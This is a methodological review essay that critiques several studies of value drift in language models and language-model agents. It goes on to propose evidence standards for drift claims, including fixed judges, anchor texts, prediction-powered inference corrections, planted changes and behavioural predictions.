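To test whether this depended on the questions, Liu and colleagues wrote five new ones for each value and estimated $\beta$ again. The new ranking of the 56 values correlated with the old one at 0.60. They conclude that the ordering is preserved, which seems too strong. If each new question is as reliable as each old one, a correlation of 0.60 implies a reliability of about 0.69 for the ten-question ranking. Nearly a third of the variance between values would come from the choice of questions and other noise.

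The evidence from a second judge is hard to interpret. The appendices twice give a correlation of 0.86 between GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, once for their scores and once for the rankings of $\beta$ that those scores produce. Two judges could easily agree more on one of these than on the other.

Agents might also simply follow confident peers, whatever the subject. To test this, Liu and colleagues had peers state their views forcefully without pushing any value. Across ten values, the agent's score then ranged over 1.94 points on average, compared with 6.12 when peers pushed the value. They attribute the difference, 68% of the movement, to the content of the value.

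The peers who pushed a value also switched their answers between yes and no, and an agent might copy such a switch on any topic. It might change its answers just as much if its peers all gave the same wrong answer about train times. A comparison with questions unrelated to values would show whether the agent was responding to the value or just copying its peers.

### What happens in longer texts and larger groups?

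The study includes one test on free text. A planner, a drafter and a reviser, all Qwen3-8B, wrote short opinion pieces together. In half the runs, the researchers told only the planner to hold a particular value strongly. GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each version endorsed that value, from 1 to 7. For national security, the average at every stage was 4.00 without the instruction and 7.00 with it. For detachment from worldly concerns, the average was 3.00 without the instruction; with it, the averages for the three stages were 7.00, 7.00 and 6.89, in order.

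The value clearly reached the final text. It is less certain that the loss along the way was negligible, as Liu and colleagues describe it, because the planner's outlines already scored at the top of the scale. A judge that gives 7 to both a very strong and a fairly strong endorsement can't show a decline from one to the other. The test also covered only two values and 36 runs, and no person rated the texts.

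For larger networks of agents, the researchers measure susceptibility by dividing the change in the final agents' scores by the size of the push given to one agent. They ignore the direction of the change, so random errors can't cancel out. If two scores each have a random error of 0.5 points, they will differ by about 0.56 points on average even when nothing has changed. With a push of 8 points, that difference would produce a susceptibility of 0.07. The averages for the six network shapes were between 0.11 and 0.21 on one version of this measure. Averaging over ten questions should make the noise smaller than in this example, but noise may still account for part of the smallest effects.

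The experiment gives good evidence that agents' answers to value-related questions move towards their peers' answers, and that this shift is much larger in some models than in others. Its evidence for the finer ranking of values is much weaker.

### Can drift in 2% of agents be told from judge error?

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, studied whether agents keep the values they are given. They had three models play about 1,200 World Values Survey respondents in online discussions, based on those respondents' details. Each respondent's survey answers set the agent's position on two dimensions, which differ from Schwartz's. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones (science, individual choice), and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (tolerance, trust, participation).

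The agents had about six conversations each, on topics such as irrigation limits and the retirement age, and kept a summary of each in memory. Gemini 3 Flash rated every agent on a five-point scale for each dimension, once for its first two conversations and once for its whole history. An agent counted as faithful if the early rating matched its assigned position, and as having drifted if the overall rating differed from the early one. A rating of "balanced" counts as a departure from either pole in the strict version but not in the lenient one.

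| Subject model | Faithful at the start (strict) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Atif and colleagues chose the judge by comparing two candidate models with two human annotators on 40 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.10 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash's agreement was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.35 with the other.

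If a judge puts 20% of agents on the wrong side of a dimension, and its errors in the early and overall ratings are independent, the two ratings will differ for 32% of agents (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) even if no agent changes. To keep this apparent drift to 6.4%, the judge would have to misplace no more than 3.3% of agents, and to keep it to 1.9%, no more than 1%. An alpha of 0.41 is no reason to expect such accuracy.

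The likely explanation is that the judge makes the same errors in both ratings. The evaluation prompt requires both in a single reply, which encourages consistency. The whole history also includes the first two conversations, which make up about a third of it. If an agent sounds traditional (−1) in its first two conversations and secular (+1) in the next four, its overall average is +0.33, so a change of 2 points appears as 1.33. If it turns secular only in the last two, its average is −0.33, and a judge might reasonably still call it traditional.

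The drift figures could be too high or too low. A few rating errors could account for all of the roughly 23 GPT-4o agents counted as drifting, while real changes in other agents may have gone unnoticed. The higher figure for Gemma might mean its values are less stable, or that it writes less clearly and so gets less consistent ratings.

The agents' instructions also favoured stability. The prompt for every turn restated the assigned values and included the words "values are deeply ingrained". We can't infer from low drift under those instructions how an agent would behave if its developer gave it values once and didn't repeat them during the conversation.

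### Does the failure really come before the drift?

Atif and colleagues call value attribution inherently subjective, treat their percentages as approximate, and ask for more judges and larger human samples. In all three models, many agents failed to express their assigned values at the start but few changed afterwards, and the researchers base their conclusion on that contrast.

However, judge error pushes these two results in opposite directions. The faithfulness test compares the judge's rating with a position taken from survey answers, so any misreading can make a faithful agent look unfaithful. The drift test compares two ratings by the same judge, so a misreading that affects both equally cancels out. A judge that consistently misreads agents would give every model low scores for both faithfulness and drift, even if the agents were faithful throughout.

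The discussion topics may add to the apparent failure. In the most common mismatch, the judge rated an agent as traditional and survival-oriented when it had been assigned traditional and balanced values (12.8% to 21.2% of agents). Atif and colleagues suggest that language models favour survival-oriented arguments. But many of the discussions were about crop prices, job losses, benefits and pensions, and the judge's definition of survival includes economic security. A real farmer with balanced values might also talk mostly about income when discussing crop prices. The researchers compared the agents' conversations with human ones for style and content, but not for values.

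They also describe this mismatch as a shift that follows repeated conversations, but their own drift figures make this unlikely. Among Gemma's agents, 10.3% were assigned to the traditional and survival-oriented group and 39.2% were in it in the final ratings, yet only 6.4% drifted, so most of the difference must have been present in the first two conversations.

In a smaller test, the researchers removed details such as age, country and religion from 82 agents. Strict faithfulness rose from 44.2% to 71% for GPT-4o and from 44.6% to 68.3% for Gemini. The 82 agents covered the combinations of values evenly, while the full sample followed the survey's distribution. Some assigned values were much easier to express than others, so part of the rise could come from the different mix. Strict drift rose slightly for each model, to 3.7%, 4.9% and 8.5%. These rates correspond to three, four and seven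 agents, compared with about two, three and five at the full sample's rates.

The safest reading is that the judge often places agents differently from the survey and rarely moves them later. Whatever the cause, this matters to anyone planning to use such agents in place of survey respondents. The result is only weak evidence that the agents' values are stable.

### Which stage of training changes a model's stances?

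*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into a chatbot. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model on example replies. Preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely.

At regular points in training, the models answered 550 questions five times each, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. A model's "value" on a topic is the average probability that GPT-4o assigned to each label across the model's answers, so its value on immigration might be 0.3 support, 0.6 neutral and 0.1 oppose.

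Drift magnitude is the change in one of those numbers between the start and end of a training stage:

$$M_s = v_s(\text{end}) - v_s(\text{start})$$

Drift time is the share of training that passes before the measured value comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the neutral share of its responses on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved the model only every 500 steps, so 0.09 probably means the change was complete by the first saved version.

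Drift time means little when the magnitude is small, because the starting value may already lie inside the interval. In one run, support for the death penalty changed by 0.00 but had a drift time of 1.00. The paper also reports some drift times inconsistently. For one training method on immigration, the drift time is 0.34 in the text and 1.00 in the full results.

The choice of fine-tuning data made a clear difference. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, raised support for immigration by 0.15 and barely changed the neutral share. This is consistent with the stances in the data, where GPT-4o classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples as supportive.

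A model can become more neutral by refusing more often, without becoming more balanced. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals. Some of the early change may also come from the model learning to answer questions, which a model trained only on raw text does poorly.

### Was the stance scorer good enough?

Two of the paper's authors checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%, though this figure may be somewhat high because they could see GPT-4o's labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93.4% of 25,000 answers.

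Even so, errors at this rate can't easily explain the largest changes, although a change of 0.03 is much harder to trust. Steady labelling errors make a real change look smaller, as they did with universalism and benevolence. If GPT-4o mislabels 8% of answers and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other two stances, the measured change is 88% of the real one, so the measured rise of 0.38 would correspond to a real rise of about 0.43. If there were no real change, GPT-4o would have to start mislabelling more than a third of the answers partway through training to produce a rise of 0.38.

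The full results show a more serious problem with some topics. The scoring prompt asks whether an answer supports or opposes "family and relationship values". Bhatia and colleagues later trained models to oppose their defined position on this topic, using preferred replies that defended traditional families and rejected replies that defended diverse families. But an answer that praises the traditional family also supports "family and relationship values" in the ordinary sense. After this training, the support share rose by 0.18 for Llama-3-3B and 0.21 for Qwen-3-4B, although the training should have lowered it.

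Similarly, training models to oppose the topic "racism" raised its support share by 0.18 and 0.17, perhaps because GPT-4o sometimes counted support for fighting racism as support for the topic. A check of 100 answers includes only about nine per topic, too few to detect this error reliably. A second judge given the same wording could easily make the same mistake.

### How much do the training methods matter?

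Bhatia and colleagues tested three methods of preference optimisation. PPO rewards preferred kinds of reply but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model and largely stops widening the gap between the two replies once the preferred one leads by a set margin.

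The researchers conclude that all three preference optimisation methods cause minimal drift or none on two widely used datasets, but "minimal" understates some of their results for one of these datasets, UltraFeedback. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than the 0.15 they report for fine-tuning on Alpaca. For action on climate change, SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. Preference optimisation still usually caused less drift than fine-tuning on WildChat.

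They suspected that the preferred and rejected replies in ordinary datasets rarely differ in stance. So they had Qwen2.5-72B write 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. They then trained models to prefer either the supporting or the opposing replies. Averaging the published results over all 11 topics gives these changes in the stance that the training favoured:

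| Method | Llama-3-3B, towards support | Llama-3-3B, towards opposition | Qwen-3-4B, towards support | Qwen-3-4B, towards opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The differences between methods are large, and they are unlikely to come from scoring error because the data and scorer were the same. But they depend on the settings, since PPO allowed more drift when the researchers weakened its penalty.

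The evidence is weaker for a narrower claim about DPO. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens stances a model already leans towards but only partly moves it towards others, and they illustrate this with Llama-3-3B on immigration. The averages for Qwen-3-4B fit this claim, but Llama-3-3B moved slightly further on average towards opposition than towards support. The vague topics make these averages harder to interpret. Abortion isn't one of those topics, and Llama-3-3B's opposition to it rose by 0.90 from a mostly neutral start.

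### What "drift" means in each study

| Study | What changes between the measurements | What the judge decides | What counts as drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The peers' answers that the agent reads | How far an answer leans towards yes | The agent's score moves with its peers' scores |
| Atif and colleagues | The conversations in the agent's history | Where the agent stands on two survey dimensions | The overall rating differs from the early one |
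| Bhatia and colleagues | The model itself, through training | Whether an answer supports a topic | The average share of a stance changes |

Two of these studies tested GPT-4o, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, GPT-4o moved by 0.41 points for each point of pressure from its peers. In the second, only 1.9% of the agents it played drifted over several conversations. Both results could be right. In the first experiment, peers with extreme views answered the same question just before GPT-4o did, and even a small movement affected the slope. In the second, the prompt kept repeating the assigned values, and a change counted only if it moved the agent into a different category.

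The changes also last for different lengths of time. An agent that follows its peers should return to its usual answers once their answers are no longer in the prompt. An agent that changes through conversation keeps the change only while the conversation stays in its memory. Only training alters the model itself. If training makes a chatbot more cautious about leaving a steady job, everyone who asks the new version about quitting to open a bakery may get different advice.

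## What evidence should accompany a claim of drift?

Suppose a judge scores how much a chatbot's career advice favors security, from 0 to 10, and the average rises from 6.4 for last year's version to 6.9 for this year's. If both versions answered the same questions, several times each, a change of topic can't explain the rise. The judge, the style of the replies or chance could still explain it, and ruling out each one takes different evidence.

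### Keep the judge fixed and rescore old texts

If the researcher kept last year's replies, one judge can score both years' replies in the same week, in random order. An update to the judge then can't raise only one year's scores. This is safest with a downloaded judge, which Zhang and Yang used for their main comparisons. They warn that a dated version of an online model doesn't give the same guarantee.

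Li proposes a set of anchor texts for projects that score new replies every week and can't keep rescoring all the old ones. People label these texts once, before monitoring starts. The current judge then rescores one at random after every few new replies. Changes in the chatbot don't affect the anchor texts, so only a change in the judge can shift their scores.

A small change in the judge takes many rescorings to detect. Li simulated streams of 1,200 items in which Gemini 3.5 Flash, a slightly more lenient judge, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro after the first 300 items.

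| Anchor texts | How often the judge rescored one | Change detected, chatbot answers | Change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 7% of runs | 7% of runs |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 100% | 83% |

When the judge and the chatbot both change at once, Li's method is designed to report only the change in the judge, because a changed judge makes any alarm about the chatbot unreliable. If the anchor scores shift, the researcher still has to score old and new replies with the same judge to find out whether the chatbot changed too.

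Zhang and Yang use about 200 calls on anchor texts to decide what to do with a new judge. If the new judge gives more than half the texts the same score, they advise against using it. If its ranking of the texts differs from the old judge's by more than either judge's ranking changes on a second run, they advise rescoring everything or keeping the old judge. If only the average score has moved, a correction may be enough.

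Anchor texts can give a wrong estimate of how much stricter one scoring model is than another. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchor texts, but by 0.73 on a larger set. Correcting the larger set's scores by only 0.45 would leave a false fall of about 0.28 standard deviations. Anchor texts should therefore resemble the replies under study, including those from the new version of the model being studied.

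If the judge is fixed and its anchor scores are steady, an update to the judge did not cause the rise. The judge could still be mis-scoring this year's replies because of something new in them, such as extra length or an unfamiliar phrase for financial safety.

### Have people label both years without knowing which is which

To check for such misreadings, the researcher can draw a random sample of replies from each year, remove dates and model names, and give the shuffled replies to the same readers. Readers who expect the new version to be more cautious then won't know which replies came from it, and readers who score harshly will do so for both years.

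Labelling each reply in the year it was produced would give weaker evidence, because people's standards can change too. Li notes that anchor texts have the same weakness if the human standard behind their labels shifts. Readers might also recognise the new version by its style. Asking them to guess the year of each reply, and checking whether they beat chance, would test for this.

### Correct the judge with a small labelled sample

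People can't read every reply, but they can measure how far off the judge is on average. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that measurement to correct the judge's average over all the replies:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(f_j - h_j)$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the judge's average score over all replies, $m$ is the number of replies that people labelled, and $f_j$ and $h_j$ are the judge's score and the human score for labelled reply $j$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for yes/no labels and shows that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. The formula doesn't require separate estimates of how often the judge misses a value and how often it wrongly reports one.

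Suppose people label 200 replies from each year. The judge scores last year's sample 0.5 points higher than people do, and this year's sample 0.9 points higher.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average over all replies | 6.4 | 6.9 | +0.5 |
| Judge minus people, on labelled replies | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Corrected average | 5.9 | 6.0 | +0.1 |

Most of the apparent drift came from the judge. If the differences between the judge and people have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of the corrected change is

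$$\sqrt{\frac{1.2^2}{200} + \frac{1.2^2}{200}} = 0.12$$

If the judge scored thousands of replies, sampling noise in its averages adds very little to this uncertainty. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.14 to 0.34, which is compatible with no drift but excludes the rise of 0.5 that the judge reported. People would have to label about 1,100 replies from each year to distinguish an estimated change of 0.1 from zero.

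The correction only works if people label replies from both years. A researcher who labelled only last year's replies would subtract 0.5 from both averages and still report a rise of 0.5. The labelled replies must also be representative of the rest. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of the method assume that researchers choose what to label without looking at earlier results. If people label only replies that the judge scored above 8, its average error on those is an unreliable estimate of its average error on the others.

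The judge may save less work than one would hope. If people's scores vary from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 200 labels a year without the judge would give a standard error of 0.15. Lowering that to 0.12 without the judge would take about 310 labels a year, so the judge saves about 110 labels a year. If the standard deviation of the judge's errors were above 1.5 points, using the judge would make the estimate worse than using people alone.

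A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the judge's scores a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{h} + \lambda(\bar{f} - \bar{f}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{f}_{\text{labelled}}$ are the human and judge averages on the labelled replies. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original formula, and setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the judge's scores from it. The method chooses $\lambda$ from the data, with a value near 0 when the judge is inaccurate.

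*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested such corrections in simulations with no real difference. Standard tests on uncorrected judge scores produced false positives, while the corrected tests kept their intended error rate. The correction can do poorly with very few labels, so the accompanying software requires at least 15 before it reports a result. In the example above, 15 labels a year would still give a standard error of 0.44.

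### How far human disagreement limits the answer

Prediction-powered inference adjusts the judge's scores towards the readers' scores, so it also carries over any mistake the readers share. If the readers all mistake kindness to strangers for benevolence, the corrected score will contain the same error.

The readers may also disagree about the change itself. Suppose three readers label the replies, and their scores imply changes of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The average is 0.1, but three other readers could easily have produced a different one. The standard error from the choice of readers is about 0.17, which is larger than the 0.12 from the choice of replies. Recruiting more readers would reduce the 0.17, but having the same three label more replies wouldn't reduce it much.

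If a single reader typically differs from the average reader by 0.9 points, 600 readings a year give a standard error of about 0.07 when each covers a different reply, and about 0.09 when three people read each of 200 replies. Spreading the readings over more replies is therefore more precise, but at least some replies need several readers to show how much the readers disagree.

If one group of readers sees a rise and another doesn't, the average won't show this disagreement, which is the most interesting result. A researcher who thinks both readings are legitimate should report each group's change separately.

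### What judges from other families add

People may label only a few hundred replies, but several model judges can score all of them. If one judge's scores rise by 0.5 and the scores from two other companies' judges don't rise, the increase probably comes from how the first judge scores.

If all three report a rise, the evidence is weaker than three separate votes. When $k$ judges' errors correlate at $\bar{\rho}$ on average, the panel is worth only

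$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 texts. With independent errors, this should have happened on fewer than one. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

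*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten judges that compared pairs of answers, so the ten provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Using different model families or styles of prompt didn't remove the shared errors. Neither study scored values, so a panel of judges that did could do better or worse.

Second and third judges are most useful when they disagree with the first. A crossed design, in which every judge scores every model's replies, can also show whether any judge scores replies from its own model family differently.

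### Plant changes of known size

A judge that gives nearly every reply the same score will look very stable, even if it cannot detect drift. Researchers can test a judge by introducing a known change into the replies and checking whether it detects the change.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates tests that reverse a text's meaning, which should change a good judge's verdict, and tests that alter only its layout, wording or length, which should not. *MAWILE* (2026) similarly attaches an expected result to every alteration. ValueFlow ran tests of the second kind by rewording questions and answers.

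For a drift claim, the planted change should have a known size. One way to do this needs no rewriting. From replies that people have already labelled, the researcher builds one collection in which 40% support security and another in which 50% do, and the judge should report a rise of 10 percentage points. Repeating this with planted changes of 0, 5, 10 and 20 points gives a line:

$$\text{recovered change} = a + b \times \text{planted change}$$

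Ideally $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. A judge with $b = 0.2$ would score a real change of 10 points as a change of only 2, so a result of no drift from this judge would be weak evidence that none occurred.

A planted change of style tests whether style alone affects the judge's scores. The researcher rewrites last year's replies in this year's style, with more sentences and more hedging, and people confirm that the advice hasn't changed. The judge's average score should stay the same. If it rises by 0.3, style could account for more than half of an apparent drift of 0.5.

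Language models can do the rewriting, but people need to check the result. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, first asked GPT-4o to write replies that each targeted one value. By their test, which relied on people who held the values, only 11.25% of the replies matched the intended value.

Rewriting can also change scores in unintended ways. Zhang and Yang gave judges either relevant or irrelevant facts about research proposals, and the irrelevant facts changed the gap between old and new judges at least as much as the relevant ones did. A study that rewrites texts to change the value they express should therefore include control rewrites, made by the same model, that don't change that value. It should count only the difference between the score changes that the two kinds of rewrite produce.

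### Should the scores reproduce Schwartz's circle?

Psychologists trust Schwartz's questionnaires partly because people's answers reproduce his circle, and researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models.

Rozen and colleagues gave six models the 57-item questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. For each model and prompt, they calculated how the 19 values correlated across the 300 sets of answers and drew a map with strongly correlated values close together. They then measured the distance between this map and one based on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. A distance of 0 means a perfect match.

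| Prompt | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| A name, demographic details or an invented persona | 0.12 to 0.75 |
| "Answer as a person that is" followed by one of the 19 values | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The value prompts gave a good match for every model, but they also supply the variation between respondents, because each simulated person starts from a different point on the circle. The model only has to fill in what else that person would care about. It could have learned this from ordinary text, in which people who love adventure rarely praise obedience, or from published descriptions of Schwartz's theory. Rozen and colleagues suggest that the pattern may emerge when models first train on large amounts of text, though it could also come from later training.

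A model can therefore reproduce the circle because it has learned how people's values are related, whether or not those values guide its advice. Judges may reproduce it for the same reason, as the GPV team suspected of ValueLlama.

The circle is also nearly useless for checking drift, because correlations don't depend on averages. If an updated judge adds 0.6 to every security score, security's correlations with the other values stay the same, so the scores could match the circle perfectly in both years and still show false drift.

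A poor match is more informative, since it suggests that the judge is flawed or that the models' values don't follow the human pattern. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pursued the second possibility in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*. They had language models extract value-laden statements from other models' outputs and name the values behind them. They then scored 693 test subjects, formed by pairing 33 models with 21 prompts, and looked for groups of values whose scores rose and fell together.

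They found five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. On one standard measure of fit, where 1 is perfect, these factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four broad groups scored 0.56, and his ten values scored 0.23. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, so all three fit poorly. On another measure, the five factors fit slightly worse than both of Schwartz's systems.

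The comparison also gave the new system an advantage. The team derived its five factors from half of the data and tested them on the other half, but used an automatic measure of word similarity to assign each narrower value to one of Schwartz's values. Some of the structure may also come from how the GPV pipeline, which produced the scores, rates text.

The five factors were right 87% of the time when predicting which of two models was safer, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four groups and 74% for his ten values. The reported spreads (9, 15 and 16 points) overlap heavily. The results give reason to doubt that Schwartz's list is the best one for language models, but they don't establish a replacement.

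### Do people who hold a value recognise it in the text?

*Value Portrait* ties its test items to people's own values. The researchers collected 104 real questions from chatbot logs and advice forums and had GPT-4o write five different replies to each. An average of 46 people rated each reply on how similar it was to their own thoughts. All 681 participants completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire. A reply becomes a test item for security if people who value security highly tend to rate it as similar to their own thoughts.

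The researchers tried the same test on samples from two existing datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA. Only 5% of the ValueNet items and 10% of the FULCRA items matched their original labels. They conclude that the remaining labels probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes.

That conclusion seems too strong. "Help your sister move house" clearly expresses benevolence, but if nearly everyone agrees with it, we can't use their agreement to identify who values benevolence most. A label can therefore correctly describe the value a text expresses even when agreement with the text doesn't reveal who holds that value most strongly. The low figures do show that the values readers see in a text poorly predict which people would endorse it.

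Chance may also have produced some of the new items. Of the 5,200 correlations between 520 replies and ten values, the team kept the 549 that were stronger than 0.3 in either direction. With 46 people, unrelated scores would pass that cutoff about 4% of the time, so chance could account for as many as 220. Repeating the ratings with new participants would show which items replicate.

Models take the test by rating how similar each reply is to their own thoughts, so it needs no judge. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to hold particular values, the scores for universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction rose as expected. But when they prompted it to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They infer that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Flaws in the test items might equally explain the result, since the items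 had been checked only on people.

Researchers could use the same replies to test a judge. A judge scoring them for security should give its highest scores to the replies that security-minded people identify with. This test would connect the judge's scores to people's priorities, which agreement with annotators doesn't do. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses the items to build profiles of models' behaviour, but cautions that a fixed set of replies differs from unconstrained behaviour.

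### Predict behaviour that needs no judge

The strongest support for a drift claim is a correct prediction about something that a judge doesn't score. If the new chatbot really gives security more weight, it should also tell more people to keep a steady job. The researcher can ask for a final answer of "stay" or "leave" and count the answers with a simple program. Suppose "stay" rises from 54% to 61% over 1,000 answers from each version. That 7-point rise is about three times its standard error, and it can't have been caused by how a judge reads the word "savings".

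This doesn't prove that a value changed, since the new version might know more about how often bakeries fail. Testing several kinds of decision helps, because knowledge about bakeries wouldn't make the chatbot recommend safer investments or quieter holidays.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) combines Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire with tests that include donations to various causes and a charity game that pits one's own gain against helping others. When the outcome is an amount of money, a program can record it without interpreting any text. But a model has no money of its own to lose, so its generosity in a game may not carry over to other tasks.

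The existing evidence on prediction is mixed. In an informal write-up on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, a researcher named Tim used a public dataset of 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. A language model had scored how strongly each answer expressed the two values. Tim treated every question as a contest and estimated a strength $\theta$ for each of 3,302 values, so that

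$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

(leaving out a term for questions worded to favour one value). These rankings predicted the results of contests that Tim had held back. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tim then tested 20 pairs of values in longer conversations, in which one model questioned another and an automated grader scored the result. The rankings again did better than chance, though less clearly for GPT-4.1-mini, whose values were closer in strength. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's strengths for "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" differed by 1.73, which implies that the first would win about 85% of contests. The difference for Grok-4 was 7.10, which implies a win almost every time.

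Language-model graders scored both the rankings and these outcomes. If the graders tend to label any vivid prose as "dramatic craft", the rankings could predict that tendency as well as the models' behaviour.

The last test measured whether a model refuses a request, an outcome that depends less on recognising values. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to each model's highest-ranked values, which generally did not affect refusals. The one exception, for Grok-4, may have been noise. The test began with only ten handwritten questions. Tim also suggests that training on refusals may override other values.

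People's questionnaire scores only modestly predicted their own choices in the study by Huang and colleagues, so we shouldn't expect even a good measure to predict behaviour perfectly. We should judge a drift claim by whether the researcher named the behaviour and the direction of the change before looking at the results.

### What to report, and how to word it

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, provide 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge, covering the context, criteria, trial phase, final set-up and evaluation. The team stresses that validity depends on how people interpret scores in a particular context, so a judge that worked well in one study still needs testing in the next.

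The first three items below adapt their questions to value scoring. The others are specific to drift.

- The judge's exact version, settings and dates of use, with the full prompt.
- How separate judgments became one score, including the treatment of absent values and any centring.
- Every judge, prompt and value inventory that the researchers tried, and any definitions they changed along the way.
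- The anchor texts' scores on each occasion.
- How many replies people labelled from each occasion, how the researchers chose them, and how far the readers agreed.
- The raw change, the corrected change and its standard error.
- How much of each planted change the judge recovered, and how much it responded to style alone.
- The behaviour that the researchers predicted in advance, and what happened.

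The third item guards against false positives. A researcher who can choose among Schwartz's ten values, his four broad groups and the five newer factors has 19 chances to find drift. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level.

Few studies will have all of this evidence, but those with less can still report their results with more modest claims. Each row in this table also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

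| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Two averages from a judge that may have changed | "The judge's average security score rose." |
| One fixed judge, the same questions and steady anchor scores | "The same judge scores the new version's replies higher on security." |
| A corrected change, based on blind human labels, that is clearly above zero | "Readers find more security in the new version's replies." |
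| Similar results from unrelated judges, and planted changes that the judge handles correctly | "The new version's replies express more security, and the change in style doesn't explain it." |
| A predicted change in behaviour, scored without a judge | "The new version gives security more weight in this kind of decision." |

In the worked example, the judge's average score rose by 0.5, but the corrected change was 0.1, with a standard error of 0.12. The researcher could fairly write, "We found no clear change in how strongly the replies express security, and a rise of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely."
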